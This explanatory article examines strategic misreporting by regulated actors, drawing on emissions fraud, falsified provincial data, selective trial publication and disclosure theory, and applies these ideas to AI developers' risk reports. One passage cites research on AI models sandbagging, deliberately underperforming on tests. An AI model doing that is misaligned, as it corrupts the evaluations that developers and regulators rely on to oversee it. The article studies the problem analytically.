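# Strategic misreporting by regulated actors under disclosure and transparency rules

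## What counts as strategic misreporting?

Strategic misreporting occurs when a firm, official or government that must report on itself departs from the truth because it benefits from doing so. The problem arises wherever the law relies on people to describe their own conduct, such as when factories report their emissions, provinces report their economic growth, or companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) report the dangers of their products. Some of them gain by understating what they report and others by overstating it.

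Hino Motors, a Toyota subsidiary that makes trucks, underreported its engines' emissions. To sell diesel engines in the United States, it needed certificates from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and its applications had to include results from its own emissions tests. According to EPA's *Court Sentences Hino Motors Ltd., a Toyota Subsidiary* (2025), the company admitted in its guilty plea that between 2010 and 2019 its engineers altered test data, ran tests improperly and made up results for tests that nobody had run. Hino used those applications to import and sell over 105,000 engines. EPA estimates in its *Hino Motors Clean Air Act Settlement Summary* that the engines emitted more nitrogen oxides and particulate matter on the road than the standards allowed.

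In January 2017, Chen Qiufa, governor of the Chinese province of Liaoning, told the provincial legislature that cities and counties had made false claims about fiscal revenues and other data from 2011 to 2014. According to Caixin Global's *Liaoning Government Admits False Growth Data from 2011-14* (2017), the revenue figures were about 20% too high overall, and in some counties more than double the real income. Local officials' promotions depended closely on economic growth, so they had an incentive to make the economy look stronger. But Beijing took the figures at face value, so it sent the province less money and collected more tax from it.

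Hino and the Liaoning officials are both regulated actors, meaning firms, officials or governments that must report facts about themselves to an authority or the public. A disclosure rule, which can be a law or a binding commitment, creates this duty. The report is whatever the actor submits or publishes in response to the rule, including anything it leaves blank. Its audience is anyone whose response affects the actor, such as a regulator, investor, customer, rival or voter. One report can have several audiences that use it differently. The Liaoning figures went both to superiors who decided promotions and to a treasury that allocated money, and the figures that pleased the superiors cost the province revenue.

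Reporting bias is the reported level minus the true level. A county that collects 100 million yuan and reports 120 million has a bias of plus 20 million; an engine that emits five units of a pollutant but is reported as emitting three has a bias of minus two. (Medical researchers use the same phrase more narrowly, for the selective publication of trial results.) Reporting bias does not indicate motive. A report counts as strategic misreporting only if it departs from what the actor knows, or could easily learn, because the departure benefits the actor. The definition includes what the actor could easily learn because an actor could otherwise escape the charge by deliberately avoiding the truth.

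### The forms it takes

The clearest form of strategic misreporting is the false statement, such as Hino's invented test results. Another is omission. Manufacturers must disclose and explain any software that could affect an engine's emission controls, and Hino left some of it out of its applications.

Selective reporting is harder to spot, because every published result may be accurate. Drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials to win approval for a new drug, but doctors mostly read the journals. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, compared the two records for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 trials that the FDA judged positive were published in a way that matched its conclusion, compared with seven of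 the other 15. None of the five negative trials of one drug, vilazodone, reached a journal. The average benefit over placebo, on a standardised scale, was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals. This reporting bias of 0.05 is half the figure for older antidepressants. The comparison cannot show who did the selecting, and journals that prefer positive findings could account for part of the gap.

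The same trials illustrate the choice of a favourable measure. A trial may fail on its main outcome, while the article about it leads with another, statistically significant result. Turner and colleagues counted such articles as misleading even when every number in them was correct.

An actor can use vague wording to mention a problem without revealing it. In October 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged four companies over what they had told investors about intrusions connected with SolarWinds, a software supplier whose product attackers had compromised. *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, explains that two of them, Check Point and Unisys, allegedly kept describing breaches in generic or hypothetical terms after learning of real ones. The charges alleged negligence, which does not require intent, and two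 SEC commissioners dissented. Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure* reports that they considered the missing details immaterial. So although the cases illustrate vague disclosure, they are weak evidence that it was strategic.

When an actor delays disclosure, the audience learns the truth too late to act on it. Hino first acknowledged in 2022 that it had falsified emissions data as far back as 2003, according to ABC News' *Toyota's truck division Hino to pay $1.6 billion*.

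Finally, an actor can avoid measuring. American states monitor their own air for compliance with federal standards, and the EPA typically lets each monitor miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, studied a monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse that delivered 88% of its scheduled readings on average. The rate fell by 28 percentage points on days for which the city had issued a pollution alert. The regulator ignores missing days, so a gap on a polluted day makes the record look cleaner even if every reported reading is accurate.

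### What it resembles

Honest error can produce the same wrong figure as deliberate misreporting. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018) note in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* that researchers broadly agree on the role of technical flaws in poor growth statistics but disagree about how much deliberate manipulation adds. A consistent bias in the actor's favour does not prove intent either, because a badly calibrated sensor can read low every day for years.

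An actor may also change the activity instead of the report. Chang (2025) found that when a Chinese region falls short of its growth target, its government raises infrastructure investment, land sales and borrowing to close the gap. Over-optimistic targets added debt worth 14.0% of GDP between 2011 and 2019. The investment may be a bad use of money, but it took place, and a growth figure that includes it can be accurate. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) describes an American equivalent. Where monitors take a reading only once every six days, satellite data show significantly worse air on the days in between, because polluters hold back when the monitor is running. Each reading is accurate, but a regulator who treats it as typical of the week will be wrong. The remedy is a less predictable schedule, which would not prevent forged readings.

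An AI model, too, may underperform on a test of its own accord. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) discuss this behaviour, called sandbagging, in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. If a developer then reports the score in good faith, the reported number is still wrong.

### How an outsider can show strategy

Few actors admit to misreporting, so the evidence is usually indirect. *Forensic Economics* (Zitzewitz, 2012) surveys research on hidden conduct, from teachers who cheat on their pupils' exams to road builders who skimp on materials. To identify misreporting, an outsider needs an independent measure of the truth, a known incentive to misreport, and a pattern that error would not produce.

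An independent measure is one that the actor cannot alter. The EPA caught Hino by testing the engines itself. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked national economic figures against satellite images of lights at night, which track economic activity and are hard for governments to manipulate. A gap between the report and the measure establishes bias, and the incentive shows who would gain from it. The evidence for strategic misreporting is much stronger when the gap widens as the incentive grows. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, found that coal plants' own readings matched satellite data less well where the emissions standard had tightened most.

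The pattern of reported figures can sometimes provide much of the evidence of misreporting by itself. Many rules contain a threshold at which something changes for the actor, and actors who adjust their figures tend to cluster just on the favourable side of it, which is called bunching. Lyu and colleagues borrowed this idea from accounting research on company profits and applied it to the growth targets of Chinese local governments from 2002 to 2015. Among prefectures (the tier below provinces), 171 results just met or beat the target and 36 just missed it. Among provinces, the counts were 39 and 11. Random error would scatter results on both sides of the target, and hard work would move the whole distribution upwards without creating a sharp jump at the target. The effect was also stronger for governors without political connections to higher officials, who presumably had more need of good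 results.

Bunching alone does not show whether officials altered the reported figures or the economy itself. To separate the two, Lyu and colleagues used changes in electricity use, freight volume and bank loans to predict growth, and treated any remaining reported growth as existing only on paper. When he ran Liaoning's party organisation, Li Keqiang, later China's premier, said he preferred much the same indicators to official statistics. The cliff was strong in the unexplained growth and fainter in the predicted growth, which suggests that local governments altered both the figures and the economy. The split is rough, since an economy can grow in ways that use little power or freight.

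The pattern may also have weakened since then. BOFIT's *Many Chinese provinces failed to hit their GDP targets last year* (2024) calls the shortfalls that provinces admitted for 2023 a healthy sign, and China Briefing's *China's 2025 Local GDP Results and 2026 Targets* reports that over half of regions missed their targets in 2025. Liaoning reported the slowest growth, at 3.7%. Willingness to report a miss is encouraging, but it does not show that the reported figure is accurate.

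*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026), a study of Chinese air monitoring, comes close to meeting the full test. It examines a reform that transferred monitoring stations from local governments to private firms chosen by the central government. Local governments then began buying more from the firms that monitored them. Conference slides of the same title (2026) report that after such purchases the stations' readings of fine particles fell by 6% while satellite measures did not change, and that officials' hopes of promotion drove the results. Environmental enforcement near the stations also became less intense after the purchases, which is hard to reconcile with the alternative explanation that governments cleaned the air right around the stations, in areas too small for satellites to detect the change.

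The evidence from American pollution monitors is less conclusive. The Jersey City monitor was out of action for 13 days in September 2013, during a traffic jam that turned out to be an act of political revenge. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, and no analysis of one outage could prove otherwise. Mu and colleagues therefore looked at all 21 alerts in the city from 2007 to 2014, and then at 1,359 monitors across the country. They compared each monitor's drop in reporting on alert days with its drop on randomly chosen dates, because breakdowns should be no more likely on alert days. Monitors with suspicious drops clustered in 14 metropolitan areas. They were also more common in counties that already violated federal standards, where further bad readings have the worst consequences.

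EPA staff who saw the results suggested innocently that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a bad spell. In Jersey City, however, the drop was much larger on the alert day than over the alert week, and one would expect preparations to be finished by then. Maintenance therefore seems a weak explanation for that monitor, but it remains possible for others, and the authors present their list as one for regulators to look into.

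### Why AI developers' reports matter

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before releasing a model, it typically runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could substantially help someone cause serious harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. It publishes results in a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A separate document, the safety framework, sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The law now requires some of this reporting, and the rest is voluntary.

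Outsiders depend on these documents because the developer controls most of what is needed to check them. It trains the model, chooses the tests, runs many of them before anyone else has access, and decides what to publish. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, but without the company's cooperation, nobody outside can repeat a test on an unreleased model or on a version without its safeguards. Nor can an independent instrument, such as a satellite, check the results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended independent verification of developers' safety claims.

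Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, argue that developers may have incentives to prevent, conceal or distort information about risk. They draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, where companies could influence what research was done and who saw the results. That history is a reason to look for misreporting by AI developers, but it cannot show that any particular system card is false.

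## When does it pay to understate, and when to overstate?

Investors value an AI developer more highly if its newest model is more capable, but a regulator may impose costlier duties on it for the same reason. Whether the developer gains by overstating or understating the model's capability in its reports depends on which audience matters more to it, and how far it goes depends on how much misreporting would hurt it. A mathematical model with one actor and one reported number is enough to make this precise.

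### The direction and size of the bias

Let x be the reporting bias and b the actor's net gain from each extra unit it reports, summed over all its audiences. b increases with rewards for high figures and decreases with punishments for them.

Misreporting also has a cost to the actor, k, which it incurs whether or not anybody checks. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) lists as costs the time and effort of falsifying and the expected loss of reputation, credibility and future influence. It adds that misreporting costs more when the information is harder, meaning easier for others to verify, as a meter reading is. Let q be the chance that someone checks the report, and f the severity of the penalty if they do. Lost reputation arguably belongs in f rather than k, since it mostly follows from getting caught.

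Assume that these costs grow with the square of the bias, so that a lie twice as large costs four times as much. This keeps the algebra short, but it is also plausible. A small adjustment can pass as rounding or judgement, whereas a large one needs invented records and people willing to invent them. The actor's total gain from a bias of x is then:

bx − (k + qf)x²/2

Here bx is what the audiences' response is worth to the actor, and the rest is the expected cost. One more unit of bias adds b to the gain and (k + qf)x to the cost. The actor does best where the two are equal, which gives:

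x = b/(k + qf)

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of b alone determines the direction of the bias. Checks and penalties, however strict, affect only its size. To predict whether an actor will overstate or understate, we therefore need to know who reads the report and what they do with it.

Suppose each extra unit of reported capability gains an AI developer 6 through its investors and loses it 9 through its regulator. Let k = 1, q = 0.1 and f = 20, so the denominator is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. If investors and the regulator read the same report, b = 6 − 9 = −3 and the developer understates by 1, for a benefit of 3 at an expected cost of 1.5. Understating by 2 would bring a benefit of 6 at an expected cost of 6, leaving no net gain.

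| Who reads the report | b | q | k + qf | Bias (x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors only | +6 | 0.1 | 3 | +2 |
| Regulator only | −9 | 0.1 | 3 | −3 |
| Investors and regulator | −3 | 0.1 | 3 | −1 |
| Investors and regulator, with more checks | −3 | 0.4 | 9 | −0.33 |
| Investors, regulator and a public that rewards achievement (+5) | +2 | 0.1 | 3 | +0.67 |

If the company can write a separate report for each audience, it overstates by 2 to investors and understates by 3 to the regulator, so the two reports differ by five units even though they describe the same AI model. At the best choice of x, the company's net gain from a report is b²/[2(k + qf)], which is 1.5 for the shared report and 6 + 13.5 = 19.5 for the two separate ones. We should therefore expect some regulated actors to resist publishing their confidential filings even when the filings contain no trade secrets. The arithmetic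 assumes that nobody compares the two reports, which would be easy for anyone who could see both.

Raising the chance of a check from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the bias in the shared report by two-thirds, but no finite amount of checking would remove it, because b is still negative. Adding a public that rewards achievement turns the understatement into an overstatement, even though investors and the regulator behave as before. The size of the bias also falls, from 1 to 0.67, so an outsider who tracked only its size would record an improvement and miss the change in direction.

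Hino could lose its certificates by reporting higher emissions and had nothing to gain, so b was negative. The Liaoning case shows that b should measure the gain to the people who write the report. For county officials there, a better chance of promotion outweighed a loss that fell mostly on the public treasury.

The value of b also depends on how much an audience relies on the report. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) notes that bias in managers' reports to investors is lower when investors know more about the underlying business, because they then rely less on the report. Independent information can therefore reduce bias even if it never leads to a penalty.

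### Why reports pile up at thresholds

So far every reported unit has had the same value to the actor. Many rules instead attach a consequence to a single level, such as a law that imposes stricter duties on AI models above a certain size. Suppose that a company has no other reason to misreport, so that b = 0, but loses L if its reported figure is above the threshold. If its true figure is a distance d above, it can avoid the loss by understating by d, which costs (k + qf)d²/2. That is worth doing as long as the cost is no more than L, which means that d is no more than:

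√(2L/(k + qf))

With L = 6 and the original denominator of 3, this distance is 2. A company 2 above the threshold would pay 3 × 4/2 = 6 to get down to it, the full amount it stands to save. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) defines a similar idea, a sender's reach, as the furthest misreport that is still at least as good for the sender as the truth, provided the misreport is certain to win the decision the sender wants.

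Every company whose true figure is up to two units above the threshold reports the threshold itself, because understating any further would add cost and save nothing more. This produces bunching, with a pile of reports at the threshold and none in the two units above it. Companies beyond that range tell the truth because a lie large enough to reach the threshold would cost too much. If the true distribution has 100 companies in each unit, 200 of them join the pile.

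If q rises to 0.4, the denominator becomes 9 and the distance shrinks to 1.15. The number of companies joining the pile falls by a little over 40%, to 115. Total understatement falls by two-thirds, from 200 units to about 67, because the companies that stop understating are the ones that had to understate the most. An investigator who counts suspicious reports will therefore see less improvement than one who can measure how false they are.

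Targets create a similar incentive, but to overstate. A government that loses L by missing its growth target will report exactly the target if its true figure is only slightly below. This is one explanation for the cliff that Lyu and colleagues found among Chinese prefectures. Some prefectures still reported narrow misses, as one would expect if officials differ in how much they fear a miss or how easily they can alter a figure, and if some report the truth.

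A test for bunching can also miss most of the misreporting, so the absence of bunching is poor evidence of honesty. The earlier company, whose shared report has b = −3, normally understates by 1. If its true figure is less than 1 above the threshold, this usual understatement already takes its report below. If the true figure is between 1 and 3 above, the company understates by more than usual and reports exactly the threshold. But companies far from the threshold also understate by 1, which shifts all their reports together and leaves no spike.

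A threshold need not be written into a rule. In Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, firms facing the threat of stricter disclosure rules voluntarily disclose more, but mostly just enough to deter the regulator. The model covers how much firms disclose, not whether it is true, but the behaviour is similar to misreporting to meet a threshold because firms stop where disclosing more would gain them nothing.

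### Why an actor may hide good results

An actor may want to conceal success if success brings a harder target. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) describes the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that a Soviet factory that met or exceeded its plan target received a higher one for the following years, which gave its manager a reason to hold back.

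The central planner behaves this way because it generally knows less than the firm about what the firm can produce. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) start from this difference in knowledge in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. Past results are the planner's best evidence of what the firm can produce, so the firm has an interest in distorting them.

In the formula, the ratchet is a future cost that reduces b. Suppose a factory manager earns a bonus of 5 for each unit reported above target, and each extra unit he reports raises the later target by 0.8. If the planner keeps the higher target for one year, the extra unit costs him 4 in lost bonus, so b = 5 − 4 = +1 and he still overstates slightly. If the planner keeps it for two years under the same bonus scheme, the cost is 8 and b = −3, so with the denominator at 3 he understates by 1.

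In Weitzman's model, a manager holds back effort and produces less, so he can report his output truthfully. He misreports when he hides goods he has already produced. The ratchet can also lead an actor to make itself look worse than it is. A power station that expects the regulator to tighten its limit after a year of low emissions has a reason to overstate its emissions, as long as the reported figure stays under the current limit.

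Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran experiments in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. The ratchet effect was substantial without competition in the labour market and nearly vanished with it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. Regulated actors seldom have a comparable choice of who oversees them. A factory cannot easily switch to another environmental regulator, and a provincial government cannot switch to another national government.

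Overstatement also has a ratchet effect, which the one-period formula leaves out. Suppose a county's true revenue was 100 last year, but it reported 120. This year's true figure is 105. If the county reports that figure, its revenue will appear to have shrunk by 12.5%. To show the actual growth of 5%, it must report 126, which increases the overstatement from 20 to 21. An official who inherits the inflated figure therefore faces a large penalty for honesty, even if he had no part in the original falsehood.

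### When opposed audiences keep an actor honest

In the worked example, investors and the regulator created opposite incentives to misreport, so the shared report was closer to the truth than either separate report, but still wrong. Under the formula, a report to opposed audiences is completely honest only if their effects cancel exactly, which would be a coincidence.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) identifies a less fragile route to honesty. It studies claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify, so k and q are both zero. Such talk is worthless when the speaker has one audience and always wants to sway it in the same direction. A firm always wants a high rating from a bond-rating agency, so it would claim to be profitable in any year, and the agency has no reason to listen. A firm negotiating with a union always wants low wage demands, so it would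 always plead poverty, and the union ignores it too.

If the firm has to make a single claim to both the raters and the union, it may be believed. Suppose that in a good year a high rating is worth 3 to the firm, because it plans to borrow heavily, while wage restraint is worth only 1. Admitting to a good year gains it 3 from the raters and loses it 1 from the union. If the values are reversed in a bad year, admitting to one loses it 1 from the raters and gains it 3 from the union. The firm is 2 better off telling the truth in both years, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

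The firm reports honestly because the truth determines which audience matters more to it. If a high rating were worth 3 and wage restraint 1 in every year, the audiences would still be opposed, but the firm would always claim to be doing well and nobody would believe it. The simple formula cannot capture this shift between audiences because it holds b constant whatever the truth is. Regulators who add an audience with opposite interests will usually shrink the bias, but they cannot assume that they will eliminate it.

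An extra audience can also make an actor less honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A referee may write less frankly if the candidate will read the letter. Heads of state who negotiate in public may only posture. In such cases the actor would tell one audience the truth in private, but has a stronger incentive to mislead the other. But an actor that would be honest with each audience separately will also be honest with both together.

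Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, applied the same idea to a firm that wants investors to think demand for its product is high and a rival to think it is low. Raghunandan (2015) explains in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)* that a private message carries no information, because the firm would overstate demand to investors and understate it to the rival. A public message can be credible, but only if it gives a range, such as "demand is between 50 and 80". The firm would be tempted to adjust an exact figure slightly, whereas a range forces it to choose between the truth and a large lie. The firm's need for capital must also be moderate. If it needs a great deal, it will overstate demand to please investors, and if it needs very little, it will understate demand to mislead the rival.

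Accounting offers a real example of reports that affect what a firm pays. When prices are rising, a firm reports a higher profit if it values the goods it sells at the price of its oldest stock rather than its newest. If it bought one unit for 100 and a later one for 120, and sells one for 150, its profit is 50 by the first-in, first-out method and 30 by last-in, first-out. The lower profit means less tax, yet many American firms were reluctant to switch to last-in, first-out in the inflationary 1970s, which puzzled economists. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that the firms also wanted to impress the stock market with their profits. Both methods were legal, so this was not misreporting, but it shows how a second audience can discourage firms from reporting low profits.

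These results depend on the type of claim. *Lobbying with two audiences*, which compares public and private communication, finds that mutual discipline disappears if the speaker can certify its statements. The speaker may then do the opposite, revealing everything to each audience in private but not to both in public. A rule that requires proof may therefore lose some of the benefit of having readers with opposed interests, although proof has obvious benefits of its own. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* reports laboratory experiments in which adding an audience changed communication as the theory predicts. Where participants departed from the predictions, they tended to stop doing so with experience. This supports the theory for unverifiable claims, but a laboratory game is very different from a filing backed by fines.

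### Can readers simply subtract the bias?

A serious objection to worrying about misreporting is that an investor who knows a company inflates its figures by 2 can subtract 2 and recover the truth. As Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) write in *Truth and Deception*, "a predictable bias cannot deceive a rational receiver".

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) explains why companies keep inflating earnings even when nobody is fooled. In its model, the market correctly expects managers to inflate earnings and allows for it, but each manager takes that allowance as given. In the earlier example of the company with an audience of investors only, b = 6 and the best bias is +2, so investors expect this and subtract 2. If the company inflates as expected, the subtraction cancels the inflation, and the company loses only the expected cost of the lie, which is 3 × 4/2 = 6. If it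 tells the truth, investors still subtract 2, and it loses 6 × 2 = 12.

The company would be better off if it could not lie. The harm in this case is waste rather than deception, and it can be serious. In Stein's model, managers pass up good investments to raise current earnings, which makes the company less valuable, but they do not forge accounts.

When readers know the actor's motive, stronger penalties may not make them better informed. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, if the actor's only cost is a penalty for departing from the literal standard, raising that penalty reduces the bias but leaves readers exactly as well informed as before.

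But readers can work out how much to subtract only if they know the actor's motive. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) modelled what happens when they do not. In their model, as Nguyen (2015) explains in *Reporting Bias*, investors cannot observe how much the manager cares about the share price. He may be about to sell shares, for example, or to buy them. His gain from each extra reported unit is the resulting change in price multiplied by how much he cares about the price. This product is the b of the simple formula, and dividing it by the cost of misreporting gives the bias as before.

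Suppose the strength of the motive averages 2 across managers, with a standard deviation of 2. Let the standard deviation of true earnings and the cost of misreporting both be 1. With these illustrative values, Fischer and Verrecchia's equation gives a price that moves by 0.5 for each unit of reported earnings. A manager with a motive of 4 then inflates earnings by 2, and a manager with no stake in the price reports the truth. Investors cannot tell them apart, so they subtract the average bias of 1 from both reports. This leaves the inflated report one unit too high and the honest one a unit too low.

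Investors know they can misread a report when they don't know the manager's motive, so they give each reported unit of earnings only half weight. If they knew the motive, they would give it full weight, and the report would remove all their uncertainty about earnings. Instead, half of that uncertainty remains. In this case, misreporting harms honest managers as well as investors.

Penalties become more useful in this setting. If the penalty for misreporting rises from 1 to 3, managers' hidden motives affect their reports less, the weight on each reported unit rises from 0.5 to about 0.79, and only about a fifth of the uncertainty remains. But Bertomeu and Cheynel add that very high penalties for departing from the official measure can make reports less informative if the measure is imperfect and the actor is also worse off when it misleads its readers. The actor then follows the measure even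 where it knows the measure is wrong.

The size of a bias is therefore also a poor guide to the harm it does. *How Much Does The Market Know* points out that bias rises when investors learn more about managers' motives, because they then respond more strongly to reports. In the example, revealing every manager's motive would double each manager's bias but let investors work out the truth completely. A regulator who saw the larger bias might wrongly conclude that transparency about pay had backfired.

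How well the objection holds in practice depends on the audience. Professional investors may have a fair idea of what a chief executive gains from a higher share price, but a provincial official's hopes of promotion are harder to observe. Some readers may not discount reports at all. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) proposes a simulation in which funders read inflated scores on AI tests as signs of quality, so money goes to the developers who submit most aggressively rather than those who serve users best. This is a possible mechanism, not evidence that funders behave this way.

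Many rules also prevent regulators from adjusting a report for suspected bias. Farrell and Gibbons note that a firm's tax bill depends directly on its reported profit, whatever the tax authority privately believes. The same is true of any duty that begins at a reported level. If a duty starts at 100 and a company reports 99, an official who strongly suspects the true figure is 101 has to check before he can impose the duty. The argument that rational readers correct for bias is therefore strongest for share prices and weakest for legal thresholds.

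### What the model leaves out

The cost of a lie rises with the square of its size, so a very small lie costs almost nothing, and the formula predicts that everyone with a reason to misreport will do so a little. Many people will not, and one can represent them by adding a fixed cost for telling any lie, such as a guilty conscience or the need to recruit an accomplice. If that cost is 2, the company with the shared report will tell the truth, because lying gains it only 1.5. With separate reports, it will still tell both lies, because one gains it 6 and the other 13.5.

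The formula also treats q, the chance of a check, as independent of the lie. But a wild exaggeration may attract an inspector, which would make large biases rarer than the model predicts. An actor may also be able to influence whoever does the checking, as Chinese local governments appear to have done with the firms that monitored their air. In that case, q is partly the actor's choice.

Even an honest inspector may be unable to discover the truth. Bertomeu and Cheynel consider an enforcer who can compare a report with the official measure but never learns the underlying facts. The enforcer cannot tell deliberate bias from flaws in the measure, so penalties have an effect only if they punish departures from the measure rather than misleading people. This problem is especially serious when the measure is new and experts disagree about what it captures.

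Within a company, the engineers who alter a test may bear most of the risk while the executives who set the deadline collect most of the gain, and neither group necessarily knows the full values of b, k and f. The actor also doesn't always know the truth it is assumed to be misreporting.

The model also requires the actor to report a number. A real actor may be able to leave the space blank, or never run the test that would produce a figure, and then there is no x to check.

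## Why can a duty to disclose produce silence or ignorance?

People can draw conclusions from what an actor doesn't disclose. If restaurants with top hygiene ratings display them in the window, customers who see no rating will guess that it was poor. In theory, this can push every actor but the worst to disclose, even without a law. In practice some stay silent, and a legal duty to disclose is the obvious remedy. But if the duty covers only what an actor already knows, the actor can avoid it by not finding out.

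### How silence unravels

Suppose regulated actors' safety levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each actor knows its own level and can prove it for free. It may withhold the figure but cannot lie about it, so the bias formula does not apply. Every actor wants readers to rate its safety as high as possible, and readers rate a silent actor at the average level of all silent actors.

If nobody disclosed, readers would rate everyone at 50, so every actor above 50 would gain by proving its level. Once those actors have disclosed, the silent ones range from 0 to 50 and readers rate them at 25. Those above 25 then disclose, and the rating falls to 12.5. This continues down to 0, because the best actor in any silent group is above the group's average and gains by leaving it. Only an actor at 0 has nothing to gain from disclosure.

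Economists call this unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. It assumes that the actor benefits from every small improvement in readers' opinion. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows what can happen if readers have only a few possible responses. In one version of its example, put on a scale of 0 to 100, a buyer takes the premium version of a product only if she expects its quality to be at least 75, and the seller earns nothing from any other sale. Whenever the quality is at least 50, the seller proves only that. The average quality of products that meet this claim is exactly 75, so she buys. A seller whose product is at 90 gains nothing by being more precise, and a seller whose product is at 60 makes a sale that would have been lost by disclosing the exact figure. Full disclosure is also a stable outcome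 here, so we cannot predict from theory alone which outcome will occur.

An authority that can only grant or refuse a licence is in much the same position as this buyer. It would do better to demand an exact figure than to accept a range.

### Why some actors stay silent anyway

Disclosure usually has a cost, because an actor may have to pay someone to verify its figure or may give useful information to rivals and regulators. Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) added such a cost to the theory of disclosure.

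Suppose that disclosure costs each actor 10. If everyone is silent and rated at 50, only actors above 60 gain by disclosing. The silent group's average falls to 30, which brings out those above 40, then to 20, which brings out those above 30. Each step is smaller than the last, and the process stops at the level t where an actor is equally well off either way. Disclosure leaves it with t − 10, and silence earns it the average of everyone from 0 to t, which is t/2:

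t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

Actors below 20 stay silent, and readers rate them all at 10. In this example the disclosure threshold is twice the cost, so nobody would disclose at a cost of 50.

Unraveling also fails if readers do not know whether a silent actor has anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that half the actors have no test result and cannot prove that they have none. Take 200 actors, 100 of them tested. The untested ones average 50. If tested actors below t hide their results, there are t of them, with an average of t/2. Readers rate all silent actors at the combined average, and a tested actor exactly at t must be indifferent between that rating and its true level:

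t = (100 × 50 + t × t/2)/(100 + t)

This simplifies to t² + 200t = 10,000, which gives t = 41.4. Tested actors below about 41 can therefore pass as untested.

If only a tenth of actors lack a result, take 1,000 actors, 100 of them untested. There are now nine tested actors for each unit of the scale:

t = (100 × 50 + 9t × t/2)/(100 + 9t)

Here t = 24.0. More generally, if a share u of actors is untested, t = 100√u/(1 + √u). Because of the square root, a few untested actors can let many others hide their results. If only one actor in a hundred lacks a result, the worst 9% of those that have one can still hide it. The untested actors suffer too, because their average safety is 50 but readers rate them at 41 in the first case and 24 in the second.

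Readers may also be unsure how much evidence an actor has. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades on internal capital before it opens to outside investors. Investors do not know when the trading began, so the manager can drop poor early returns and present the rest as the whole record. Even a long record does not rule out earlier losses. In Jiang's model, some managers include a few bad early weeks, because investors would group a manager who showed nothing with the worst funds. Readers have the same reason to doubt any safety report that could have left out earlier test runs.

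### What theory now predicts

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines these explanations by treating every obstacle to disclosure as a cost that only the actor knows. The Jovanovic and Verrecchia models assume the same cost for everyone, while Dye's model assumes zero cost for actors with a result and infinite cost for those without one.

A cost of disclosure does not always produce silence, contrary to a common claim. Suppose that disclosure costs an actor a tenth of its safety level instead of a flat 10. An actor with safety level t then keeps 0.9t by disclosing and gets t/2 if it is the best of the silent group. It prefers to disclose at every level above 0, so silence unravels completely.

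Unraveling can also occur when disclosure has a flat cost, if very bad outcomes are common enough. In one example from Bertomeu and colleagues, the average silent actor is always at least one unit worse than the best silent actor, wherever the silent group begins on the scale. If disclosure costs less than one unit, the best silent actor always gains by disclosing, so no group stays silent. But where full disclosure and partial silence are both possible, they argue that partial silence is more plausible, because actors who would benefit from a more favorable interpretation of silence could persuade readers to adopt it.

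When costs differ among actors, some will disclose bad news and others will withhold good news. Company data are consistent with this prediction. Bertomeu and colleagues examined 19,060 firm-years in which managers could choose whether to forecast the next year's earnings. If every firm had the same cost, or if the only obstacle were that some managers had no forecast to publish, no manager would publish a forecast below some threshold. The actual forecasts include plenty of bad news, although on average they are 0.21 standard deviations above what analysts expected.

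Their regression implies that managers issue a forecast about 38% of the time when earnings turn out one standard deviation above analysts' expectations, and about 30% of the time when they are one standard deviation below. Silence is therefore only weak evidence of bad news. The estimated disclosure cost averages 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, but varies so much that it is negative in about a third of cases, meaning that the manager would gain from disclosure even if the news were neutral. These costs cannot be estimated from the data without assuming that they are unrelated to the news.

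### Are readers suspicious enough?

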